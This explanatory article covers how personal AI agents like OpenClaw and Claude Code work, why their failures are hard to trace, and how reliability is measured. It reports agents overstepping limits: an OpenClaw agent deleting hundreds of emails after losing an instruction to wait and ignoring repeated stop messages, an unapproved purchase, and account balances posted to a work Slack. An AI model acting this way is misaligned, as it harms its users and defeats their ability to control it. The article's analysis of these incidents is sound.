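# Why personal AI agents fail in ways their users cannot explain

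## How a personal AI agent works and what records it leaves

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out everyday tasks for one person, such as answering email, booking travel, shopping or writing code. Like a chatbot, it is built on a large language model, but it also has tools that let it read a calendar, send a message or run a command. It keeps using these tools until the task looks finished. If someone types "move my dentist appointment to next week", a chatbot will suggest phoning the practice, while an agent with access to the calendar and the booking site will try to move the appointment.

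Agents of this kind reached a wide public in 2026. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent released by the developer Peter Steinberger in November 2025, runs on the owner's computer or in the cloud and takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps. The owner chooses which company's model to connect to it. DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed* reported millions of installations within days of the project's breakthrough in late January. Instinct, a start-up founded in 2025, and Meta, with its assistant Muse, offer similar agents as finished consumer products. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that Instinct closed a $1 billion funding round in late September at a valuation of $10 billion. It also cited an estimate by the research firm Apptopia that Muse was installed about 2.8 million times in the 12 days after its launch that month. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, estimates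 that purchases and bookings made through his agent total close to $1 billion a year. The installation counts and Shinn's estimate don't measure how many people regularly let an agent act for them. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code are a related type. Claude Code runs in a terminal window and is used mostly for software, but it can also write documents, search files or do anything else that a command line allows.

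### From a request to an action

Suppose the owner adds to the dentist request that the agent must keep the old appointment until the practice has confirmed a new one. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot access the calendar or the booking site directly. The software around it, called the harness, builds its prompt, runs its tools, manages its memory and asks the owner for approvals. Anthropic's *Glossary* makes this distinction: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

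When the request arrives, the harness assembles a prompt. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model has no access to earlier messages or a list of its tools unless the harness includes them. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the parts of the prompt: a base prompt, text about the agent's skills, a set of context files and any settings for that run. Claude Code also adds material that the user didn't type, including project instructions and notes about changed files. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that when Claude follows a rule the user didn't write, the rule may have come from one of these additions. The owner may therefore never have seen some of the text that steers the model.

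Some of that text comes from stored memory, which is a set of files that outlast the conversation. OpenClaw keeps separate files about the user, the rules for the agent's behaviour and its tools, plus a few others, and both the owner and the agent can edit them. In Claude Code, the model writes its own notes from the user's corrections and preferences. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first, so a preference further down does not reach the model at that point.

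All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. The conversation so far, the contents of files and the results of earlier tool calls share this space. As a long session nears the limit, the harness makes room by replacing older parts of the session with a summary, a process called compaction. Claude Code clears old tool results first and then summarises the conversation. The summary keeps the user's requests, but Anthropic says that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The main instruction file survives because the harness reads it again from disk. A condition that the owner typed into the conversation on Monday can be lost by Thursday if the same session is still running. One OpenClaw agent deleted its owner's email after compaction had dropped an instruction.

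The model now receives the prompt and usually writes some reasoning about what to do. Then it writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something. In the dentist case, the model might first request all calendar entries that contain the word "dentist". OpenClaw checks the arguments of a call against a template before it runs the tool. This check can catch a missing or malformed value, but it cannot detect that the agent picked the wrong appointment.

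Tool permissions determine which tool calls an agent can make without asking its owner. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves every file edit and shell command. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a separate model reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classes as risky. This spares users a stream of requests that they would soon approve without reading, but they also see fewer actions as they happen. Claude Code can restore files to an earlier state, but Anthropic notes that this does not reverse actions on remote systems, which would include a dentist's booking system.

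The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model uses it to take the next step. The cycle repeats, sometimes dozens of times. A run is one attempt at one task, from the request to the last step. It normally ends when the model writes a reply instead of another tool call. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that in an ordinary session the model itself judges whether the work is complete. Anthropic's remedy is to give the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite, and let it continue until the check passes. Programmers often have a test suite already. For a dentist appointment, an equivalent check could be whether the calendar still contains an appointment, but somebody would have to think of it and set it up.

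### What one run leaves behind

A trace is the ordered record of a run. The trace below is invented. It assumes an agent that runs on the owner's computer, receives the owner's messages through a messaging app, and uses a commercial model whose provider does not share the reasoning text.

| Line | Event | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner's message: "Move my dentist appointment to next week. Keep the old one until the new one is confirmed." | On screen, and in a local file |
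| 2 | Harness adds its own instructions, the date, the list of tools and a stored note that the owner prefers mornings | Local file |
| 3 | Tool call: find dentist appointments. Result: success, Friday 9 October, 9:30 | Local file |
| 4 | Reasoning text: "Rescheduling means cancelling the old booking and making a new one. Cancel first." | Provider only |
| 5 | Tool call: cancel the Friday appointment. Result: success | Local file |
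| 6 | Tool call: search for free mornings, 12 to 16 October. Result: success, none found | Local file |
| 7 | Reasoning text: "Nothing next week. Offer the week after." | Provider only |
| 8 | Reply: "Your dentist has no free mornings next week. Shall I try the week after?" | On screen, and in a local file |

The owner sees lines 1 and 8 and has no reason to worry, yet the Friday appointment is gone. No error message appeared because every tool returned "success". This is a silent failure, a run that ends without an error although the agent did the task wrongly or not at all. Anyone who opens the local file and remembers the condition in line 1 can see in line 5 what went wrong. Line 2 also matters because the practice may have had free afternoons that the search missed because of an old note about mornings. Any record of why the agent cancelled first would be in line 4, which the owner cannot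 read.

Real products follow this pattern with variations. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, the file also holds records of the requests sent to the model. OpenClaw stores the conversation, tool calls and compaction summaries in a small database on the machine that runs the agent, according to its *Session state on disk*. If that machine is a rented server, the files on the owner's own computer will not show what the agent is working from, according to OpenClaw's documentation. OpenClaw also keeps a separate audit ledger, which lists events and their result codes but omits messages, tool arguments and tool results, so in the dentist case it would show only successes.

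Users may not see even ordinary errors. OpenClaw shows an automatic warning about a failed tool only when the run ends with that failure and the user would otherwise get no reply. If the model has written any answer for the user, the warning does not appear, and no setting changes this. The user may then not learn of the error unless the answer mentions it.

The reasoning text is the hardest part to obtain. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text to the application. An application can get a summary written by a different model, but by default Anthropic's current models return no text, only an encrypted copy that the application must pass back unread. In *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his session log to inspect the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature and no text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*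 says that the company's interface for developers also hides reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that make up the reasoning, although they take up room in the context window and customers pay for them.

### Why a log often does not contain the cause

Most people who have dealt with a computer problem have used a log, even if they did not call it that. A columnist for the Japanese technology site @IT gives the example of a laptop that suddenly slows down. He opens the activity monitor and finds the process that is using up the processor. He says this method works because of determinism, the property that the same input always gives the same result. If f(x) = 2x + 3, for example, f(10) is always 23. A program behaves in much the same way, so an engineer who knows the input can run it again, watch it take the same path and stop where it goes wrong. Ordinary software does have some faults that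 do not repeat reliably, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two events, but engineers regard them as exceptions.

Ordinary software also usually reports an error when it fails. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents running, includes a sample log from a refund service in which one component passes on a field named "reason" while the next requires a "refund reason code". The log contains a warning about the mismatch and, a third of a second later, an error that names the missing field. The service consists of agents, so the example shows that logs still work on agents when the fault is one that ordinary software could also have.

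The same survey describes two failures that a conventional check would miss. In one, which is close to the dentist case, a medical scheduling agent is told to keep an appointment until it has confirmed a new slot, but it cancels too early and finds no replacement. Every tool call can still return a success code. In the other, an expense agent reads a receipt, classifies it, checks it against policy and submits it. Each step completes normally, but the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and the company pays for it. Each event in both logs looks normal, and ordinary monitoring software does not check whether the events match what the user or the company wanted.

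Repeating the run helps less than it would with ordinary software, because the model works out its steps afresh each time. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given all the text so far. In most set-ups the system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Whether "cancel" comes before "book" depends on a few of these draws, and every later step builds on the outcome. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of harness design, observe that models often derive long procedures anew instead of following them the same way each time. They see written, reusable procedures as a way to reduce this variation. If a request leads to the wrong order in 3 runs out of 100, the agent's owner can get correct results for weeks and then a failure,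 although the software has not changed. An owner who repeats the request to find out what happened will most likely see the agent do it correctly.

Even if the draws were not random, the trace would not show why the agent chose to cancel first. In ordinary software, the rule behind a decision is written in code that people can read. An agent's choice comes from arithmetic on billions of numbers, and the trace holds only the text that went in and the text that came out. Wang and colleagues propose also recording some of the model's internals, such as token probabilities and activity in the hidden layers. Organisations that run an open model on their own machines can do this, but people who use a commercial model over the internet cannot. Such a recording might show that the model was close to choosing differently, but it would not explain the choice. The agent's reasoning text may not give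 the real grounds for an action either, although its plain English makes it look like an explanation.

Traces can still help a reader who pays attention to their meaning. Wang and colleagues tested this with 32 small tasks in areas such as order processing and data publication. They ran each task three times and, in 72 of the 96 runs, deliberately altered one decision, for instance by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip a policy check. A monitor built on a language model and given the complete trace flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones. Another module identified the exact step at which each fault began. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because the workflows were short and the researchers had planted the faults themselves. The experiment also showed the limits of finding a fault late. When repair started only after a run had ended, the final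 result was correct in 99 percent of cases, against 25 percent without any repair. However, the share of runs without an unsafe operation stayed at 50 percent, because a later repair cannot undo an irreversible step. The dentist's patient could likewise lose the Friday slot to someone else before reading the trace.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Complaints that agents are "black boxes" tend to conflate three questions that have different answers and need different remedies. The first is whether the event was recorded. This concerns observability, which is how fully someone can reconstruct what a system did from its records. The second is whether a particular person can understand the event. This concerns comprehensibility, which depends on the reader and is the extent to which they can use the records to see why something happened and predict what comes next. The third is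 how far that person should rely on the agent. Their trust is calibrated when their reliance matches how likely the agent is to succeed at the task.

A shop owner who uses Claude Code to maintain her website has a good deal of observability, whether she knows it or not, because a file on her laptop records every command and result. If she has never programmed, she won't understand the file, and Anthropic describes its format as internal and liable to change between versions. She keeps relying on the agent as much as before because it worked well last month.

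Suppose an agent leaves almost no record and only shows a notice on the screen: "Not sent. Sending email requires your approval." The owner understands what happened and can predict what will happen next time, so this event is comprehensible to him even though it is barely observable. He can still trust the agent far too much. He may conclude that it is cautious in general and give it access to his calendar, where no approval rule applies.

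A user can have calibrated trust in an agent without seeing its traces or being able to explain its failures. Suppose a woman has let an agent book restaurants forty times, and it got thirty-eight right. She doesn't know why the other two went wrong. She lets it book dinners, since a mistake there does little harm, but she books her own flights. Her reliance fits the evidence she has. People rely on weather forecasts in the same way, without knowing meteorology. Her tally gives her little evidence, though, about how the agent would do on a different task, or on the same task after the company has changed the model.

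A user's reliance on an agent can change quickly without any of this information. Globes reports that Katie Jacobs Stanton, who founded the venture capital firm Moxxie Ventures, cut off Instinct's access to her inbox after the agent sent a message in her name without her approval. She said that each successful action adds a little trust and a single unapproved one can destroy it. Whether her reaction was calibrated depends on how often the agent does this, and one event is weak evidence of that. But she may reasonably have decided that even rare unapproved messages in her name were unacceptable.

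## The OpenClaw agent that lost an instruction and deleted email

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted many of Summer Yue's emails even though she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, so her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. She soon gave a plausible public explanation, but outsiders cannot check it without the records on her computer.

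### What happened

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox", a test account, so she gave it her real one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was by then already archiving old email from some of her accounts. She asked it to treat this inbox differently: "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", but "don't action until I tell you to."

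The blogger Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's X posts of 23 February, with a description of her screenshot. The screenshot shows the agent running one command after another, with comments in the code. One comment describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that is not on a "keep list". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on and whether the agent could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the programs by hand. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later telling the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

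Reports differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly reports more than 200. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and the OECD incident database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both give "hundreds". IBTimes UK reports thousands, and Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports the entire inbox. The posts by Yue that these outlets quote contain no number, and none of the reports cites a count from the mailbox itself. "Hundreds" is the safest reading because it agrees with the only specific figure and because Yue stopped the agent while it was still looking for old mail.

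### How the instruction could disappear

Yue said that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. According to a Chinese developer's commentary on the source code, *对话历史越来越长,OpenClaw 是怎么「压缩」掉的?*, OpenClaw summarises the oldest messages instead of discarding them so that an agent halfway through a task still has a record of what it has already done.

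VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, describes how compaction works in a 200,000-token context window. OpenClaw keeps 20,000 tokens in reserve by default, so compaction is due when the session reaches about 180,000. About 4,000 tokens before that point, the harness inserts a hidden turn that prompts the model to save anything important to a file. The model then writes a summary that replaces the older messages, while roughly the last 20,000 tokens stay word for word.

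The hidden turn is meant to save important information, but it can fail in at least two ways. VelvetShark's recommended settings prompt the model for "lasting notes", and the model may not count a condition about one inbox on one evening as a lasting note. The turn may also never happen. If a session has 175,000 tokens and a tool returns 30,000 more, the total exceeds the window and the model's provider rejects the request. OpenClaw then compresses everything at once without saving anything first. It is unknown whether either failure occurred in Yue's session.

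Even a competent summary can leave out a crucial instruction. According to VelvetShark, summaries usually keep file paths and identifiers, and what they most often lose is instructions typed into the conversation. Suppose the summary reads, "The user wants old email in this inbox archived or deleted." That describes the subject of Yue's request fairly well but omits the condition that made the request safe.

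A rule in a file survives compaction because OpenClaw rereads the file from disk at every turn. AGENTS.md holds rules for the agent's behaviour, and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and preferences. But by default OpenClaw cuts off any such file after 20,000 characters and does not load MEMORY.md in group chats. The model can also disregard a rule it has received because, as VelvetShark points out, prompts don't enforce rules.

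Weeks of testing might never have exposed the problem if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Suppose, for illustration, that each email takes up 600 tokens, OpenClaw's own instructions take up 10,000, the window holds 200,000, and compaction starts at 180,000. A session with 50 test emails would reach only 40,000 tokens. An inbox of 400 emails would need 250,000, so compaction would start after about 283 of them, because (180,000 − 10,000) / 600 ≈ 283. A summary would replace the first 250 emails and everything Yue had typed before them, while the last 33 or so would remain in full. The agent would then open the next email without her exact words in its context.

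Repeating the small test would not have helped. By default, OpenClaw starts a new session at 4 a.m. every day, so 50 emails a day for three weeks never add up to a full context window. The agent may never have compacted its context during the test, however well it performed. A larger window, which Tom's Hardware reports some commenters recommended, would only raise the threshold, since 2,000 emails at 600 tokens each would overflow even a window of a million tokens.

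Losing an instruction to wait does not by itself make an agent delete email, so compaction cannot be the whole explanation. The agent may have started deleting because it was already working on an archiving job. Another user on X suspected that Yue's instruction files told the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central, she replied that she had removed all such lines she could find, and added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." It is not known whether any such line remained. If one did, it would have made matters worse, because OpenClaw would have reloaded it at every turn after the condition she had typed was gone.

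### What she could have seen

Yue could have learned about the risk from the documentation before the run. OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026) describes how compaction works, in a version from shortly before the incident. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* now adds that bulky tool results, which a large inbox produces in quantity, can cause frequent compaction. OpenClaw's /context list command shows which files the model receives, but it would not have shown that her condition was missing from them, so she would have had to know what to look for. The chat does not show whether a rule will last or may disappear after a few hundred emails.

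During the run, Yue could see the agent's commands on her phone, and she understood them well enough to object. The compaction was harder to notice. According to the documentation from that time, the message "Auto-compaction complete" appears only in verbose mode, a setting that shows more technical detail. Other users had to type /status to see how many compactions had occurred. Yue may have had verbose mode on, because her screenshot is full of tool call details, which VelvetShark says that mode shows. If so, the notice could have appeared further up in the chat. Her version of OpenClaw is unknown, so this is a guess.

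The notice would have told her only that compaction had taken place. A user would need to know how compaction works to realise that an earlier instruction might be missing. A more useful message would have been "Older messages summarised. No longer in the agent's context: 'don't action until I tell you to'." The harness would have to compare the summary with what the user had typed to produce this message. Alternatively, it could carry the user's messages over word for word. Yue's 19-word instruction would have taken up perhaps 25 tokens in a window of 200,000.

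The best evidence about the cause is probably in a file on the Mac mini. OpenClaw kept its transcripts in text files at the time, and compaction leaves the original messages on disk even though the model no longer receives them. According to OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide, compaction also adds an entry containing the summary, a pointer to the first message kept in full, and the token count before compaction. Anyone with access to the file can check whether the summary still includes the instruction to wait. If it does, Yue's explanation is wrong, and the model ignored an instruction it still had. If the instruction is missing, her explanation becomes much stronger.

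The posts that the press quoted do not show whether Yue made this check, but they do show that she asked the agent about the deletions. It replied that it had violated her instruction, apologised, and saved a new rule to show a plan and get approval before acting. The apology is weak evidence of the cause, because her message had already told the agent what it had done wrong.

The diagnosis therefore rests on Yue's own account, with no known independent analysis of her session. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that the public has no session logs, no full transcript and no report from OpenClaw's developers. CoClaw is unreliable on some details, such as dating her post to 20 February and saying she encouraged the agent to be proactive, but the public record does look as thin as it describes. The OECD entry consists of an AI-generated summary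 and a classification. VelvetShark knows the software well and presents compaction as the established cause, but cites public documentation, bug reports and personal experience, and does not claim access to Yue's files.

At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, used the case to ask how companies can build accountability into agents. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she wants an end-to-end audit that shows what went wrong and who is responsible. An audit of Yue's inbox could start with the compaction entry in that file.

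### Authorisation as a rival explanation

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that the problem in this and similar incidents is what people authorise. Users approve a task in everyday language, such as "sort out my inbox", while systems check single operations, such as whether the agent may run a certain command. The harm, however, comes from the combined outcome of many operations. Huang notes that a record could contain 47 user approvals without showing where they lead. On this view, better visibility does little good if people watch only the individual steps. In one of Huang's examples, an Amazon coding tool decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. Engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to make that decision.

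Much of this fits Yue's case. She watched the commands appear, understood them, objected three times and still lost her email. Her condition limited what the agent was authorised to do, but it existed only as a sentence in a chat, and the agent's mailbox access allowed it to delete email. If she had given it read-only access, she would have lost no email even if compaction had removed the sentence.

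Huang's point about sequences fits this case less well, because it applies when each operation looks acceptable and only the total is harmful. Yue had forbidden the first deletion as clearly as the two-hundredth, so a check on single operations would have caught the failure at the start. Huang in effect concedes this by saying that Yue had specified the outcome she wanted and the agent's memory system dropped it.

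Still, it is not obvious what such a check should have the user approve. Few people would carefully read hundreds of separate requests to delete an email. If the harness instead asked for approval once per command, a single "yes" to a command that loops through the inbox could cover hundreds of deletions. Huang's distinction between operations and outcomes helps here. Yue would have needed to see the outcome, a list of the emails about to be deleted, and approve or reject it.

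Huang mentions a Google DeepMind proposal, Intelligent AI Delegation, under which each stage of an agent's plan would explicitly state what the agent is allowed to do. In Yue's case, it might have allowed the agent to read email and make suggestions, but not to delete anything until she had approved the list. If software outside the model enforced this limit, it would apply no matter what the summary left out. VelvetShark similarly advises using permission gates and tool restrictions for anything that matters.

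Better authorisation would probably have prevented the loss whatever its cause. Weak authorisation explains the size of the damage, but not why Yue, an expert on AI alignment, thought that a sentence in a chat was enough. By her own account, she had become overconfident because the same procedure had worked for weeks. She had no warning that her instruction could lapse in a longer session, and a user who doesn't know that a rule is temporary has little reason to set up a stronger one. This poor visibility helps to explain why she took the risk and why the cause of the loss is still uncertain.

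### What OpenClaw changed afterwards

After the incident, PC Gamer quoted a reply on X saying that the word "stop" on its own makes OpenClaw abort whatever it is doing. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue this command was hard-coded, meaning that the harness acts on it without relying on the model to decide. None of Yue's four messages was just that word. PC Gamer's writer found this odd enough to wonder whether the story was real, but conceded that people may act differently when they panic. A user would also have little reason to expect "STOP OPENCLAW" to work less well than "stop".

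OpenClaw version 2026.2.24-beta.1, numbered for the day after Yue's post, recognizes more stop phrases. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the additions include "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, the exact words "do not do that", and equivalents in several other languages. The notes do not name Yue, but two of the additions match her messages. Under the new rules, her 6:01 message would have stopped the agent. Her 6:02 message, "Stop don't do anything", might still have failed, because it is not among the examples and a stop phrase must still be the whole message.

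VelvetShark reports that OpenClaw also fixed several compaction bugs in late February. OpenClaw's *Compaction: preserve opaque identifiers in summaries* records a change that by default tells the summariser to retain identifiers. This helps an agent find the right message or file again, but it doesn't cover conditions such as "wait for my approval". OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets owners choose which sections of AGENTS.md the harness reinserts after compaction, but this protects only rules that somebody has already put in the file.

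According to OpenClaw's current documentation, when the older history is too long even for the summariser, the summariser receives a sample that includes older messages from the user. This makes a typed instruction more likely to survive, though the summariser can still leave it out. Even with these changes, the software does not enforce conditions typed in the chat. Claude Code can also lose instructions typed early in a conversation.

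According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), version 2026.9.2 later added support for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, including a way for users on supported connections to correct ongoing work without waiting for the model to finish its response. Such a correction might reach the agent sooner than Yue's messages did, but unlike a hard-coded stop command, it works only if the model follows it.

Researchers could test Yue's explanation without her files by giving the same agent copies of a 50-email inbox and a 400-email inbox. They would either type the instruction to wait for approval in the chat or store it in AGENTS.md, and run each of the four combinations many times. If the agent deleted email without approval only when the inbox was large and the instruction was in the chat, compaction would be the likely cause. If it also deleted email without approval when the instruction was in the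 file, losing the chat instruction could not be the whole explanation.

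## How often agents fail, and what weeks of success show

In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal spoke to people whose personal agents had worked well for weeks and then done something unexpected. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, had used Instinct for about a month to shop, schedule Ubers and book flights. She says in the report, which Mint also carried, that it works perfectly 90 percent of the time. After returning a swimsuit, she asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same site. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini. Benning says that credit card purchases need approval through such a link, but that this one used store credit and bypassed it. She could not cancel the order.

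Shane Mac, a start-up chief executive in Nashville, had two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" was linked to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. An employee told him that a message in the team's Slack showed his account balances, the costs of a house project and his Netflix charges. When Mac demanded an explanation, the agent replied, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period." Mac concluded that it had confused chat groups with similar names. His read-only setting kept the agent from moving money but not from sharing what it had read.

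Shalini Dinesh, in Austin, had Meta's Muse organise her son's 13th birthday party. Muse sent the parents a release form, found restaurants that could cater for the guests' allergies and chose the goody bags. But two of the invited children had the same first name, and Muse merged them into one guest. Dinesh noticed because she checked the list herself.

In all three cases, something had changed that the user had no reason to think mattered. Benning paid in a different way, Mac had two chats with similar names, and Dinesh's list contained a repeated name. (For Summer Yue, it was the size of the inbox.) Benning probably thought the rule was "the agent asks before it buys". By her account, the rule was "the agent asks before it charges a credit card". Both rules give the same result whenever she pays by card, so she could have made a hundred card purchases without discovering the difference.

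These explanations come from the users, and the report includes no logs to confirm them. Mac says the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. Another of Benning's complaints fits the pattern less well, because nothing obvious had changed. Instinct booked her a dinner on an evening when she had other plans. She says the agent had this information, so it may have failed to use it.

### What thirty good runs can show

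Benning's 90 percent is an impression, but a user who keeps count can work out how much a record without failures shows about an agent's reliability. If an agent fails with the same probability q on every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time has about a 4 percent chance of completing 30 runs without a failure, since 0.9^30 ≈ 0.04.

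The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest remaining rate, q, is the 95 percent upper bound. For n runs, it solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 30 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. After 100 runs the limit is about 3 percent, and after 300 it is about 1 percent. Someone who gives an agent one errand a day and sees no failure in six weeks can rule out only rates above about 7 percent, though the true rate may be far lower.

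The calculation also depends on the user noticing every failure. The patient in the invented dentist example would have counted that run as a success until Friday. The agent must also stay the same, but Claude Code users had six weeks of degraded performance.

The most important assumption is that the next task resembles the earlier ones. Suppose one purchase in 50 uses store credit, and the agent always skips approval for those. The chance that a user's first 30 purchases include no store credit is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent, so more than half of all users would have a perfect record after 30 purchases. They could quote an upper bound of 10 percent on the failure rate for card purchases, but they would have no data on store credit and so couldn't rule out any failure rate there.

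So thirty varied errands test an agent better than thirty similar ones. Benning could have tried a small purchase with store credit first, but only if she had suspected that the payment method mattered.

### Why long tasks fail more often

A small error rate per step adds up over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent cannot recover from an error, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right would complete about 61 percent of 50-step tasks. To complete 90 percent of them, it would need to get about 99.8 percent of steps right.

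Agents do recover from some errors, though. If an agent with a 1 percent error rate notices and repairs four out of five errors, only 0.2 percent of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61 to about 90 percent. An agent can recover from a search that returns nothing by searching again, but it cannot undo a message that has already reached the wrong people.

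Errors are not independent either. Suppose the average error rate is still 1 percent per step, but all the errors occur in one task out of ten, where the agent meets a website it cannot use properly and gets 10 percent of its steps wrong. It will fail almost all of those tasks and complete the rest, so its overall success rate is again about 90 percent. The risk per step can also rise during a task if an early misunderstanding stays in the context window or the growing context makes the model less accurate. In that case, p^n estimated from short tasks will instead overestimate the success rate on long ones.

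*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models and concluded that success usually falls faster than the formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8 percent of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33 percent, but the model completed 22 percent. The average across all ten models fell less than the formula predicts. It went from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, while the formula predicts 34 percent for a model that starts at 76.3 percent. On the longest tasks, the average rose slightly, to 52.1 percent. The formula helps explain why long tasks are risky, but these results give little reason to trust it as a forecast for a particular agent.

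### How researchers measure reliability

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks completed in a single attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure leaves out much of what a user needs to know. The paper, by researchers at Princeton University, sets out four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

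| Dimension | What it means | How the researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same outcome each time, with similar actions and costs | They run each task five times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Tool errors, changed data formats and reworded requests do little harm | They divide accuracy under these conditions by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence matches its results | They subtract the average squared gap between confidence and outcome from 1 |
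| Safety | Violations of set rules are rare and mild | They multiply the share of runs with violations by their average severity and subtract the result from 1 |

Each task's outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures whether results repeat, not whether the agent succeeds. For predictability, the squared gap between confidence and outcome is 0.81 when an agent claims 90 percent confidence and fails. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

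Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests under company rules. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

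Reliability lags behind accuracy on these measures, but by less than the raw figures suggest. The weakest model in the tracker completes 16.7 percent of the tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the top model completes 74.6 percent and scores 0.87. The difference in reliability looks small partly because the weakest model's score left less room for improvement. The top model has closed 70 percent of the distance between the weakest model's accuracy and a perfect score, and 58 percent of the corresponding distance in reliability. The weakest model also scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen models, presumably because it fails so many tasks every time.

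The researchers also corrected their February results. An error in the formula had given a consistency score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so the early scores of 30 to 75 percent were too low. The corrected scores on the tracker range from 55 to 87 percent. The team also found and blocked ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers. Their tests used only one harness for each set of tasks and, where possible, a setting that reduces random variation between runs. A consumer product such as Instinct might do better or worse.

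Some of the findings apply directly to the Journal's cases. Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Few users would think of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as different requests. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. The order doesn't matter in many tasks, but in the dentist example it determined whether the patient kept the appointment.

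Asking an agent how confident it is may not reveal which runs failed. According to Rabanser and colleagues, recent models have improved at estimating their overall success rate but, on GAIA, not at identifying which tasks they got wrong. If an agent reports 80 percent confidence for every errand and completes 80 percent of them correctly, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help its owner decide which results to check. Models can also greatly underestimate their success rate. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which applied the same framework to tasks that involve reproducing scientific results, five OpenAI agents succeeded in 93 percent of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1 percent.

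### The difference between a 50 percent and an 80 percent success rate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first times skilled people on each task, mostly in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that relates this time to the agent's chance of success. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone.

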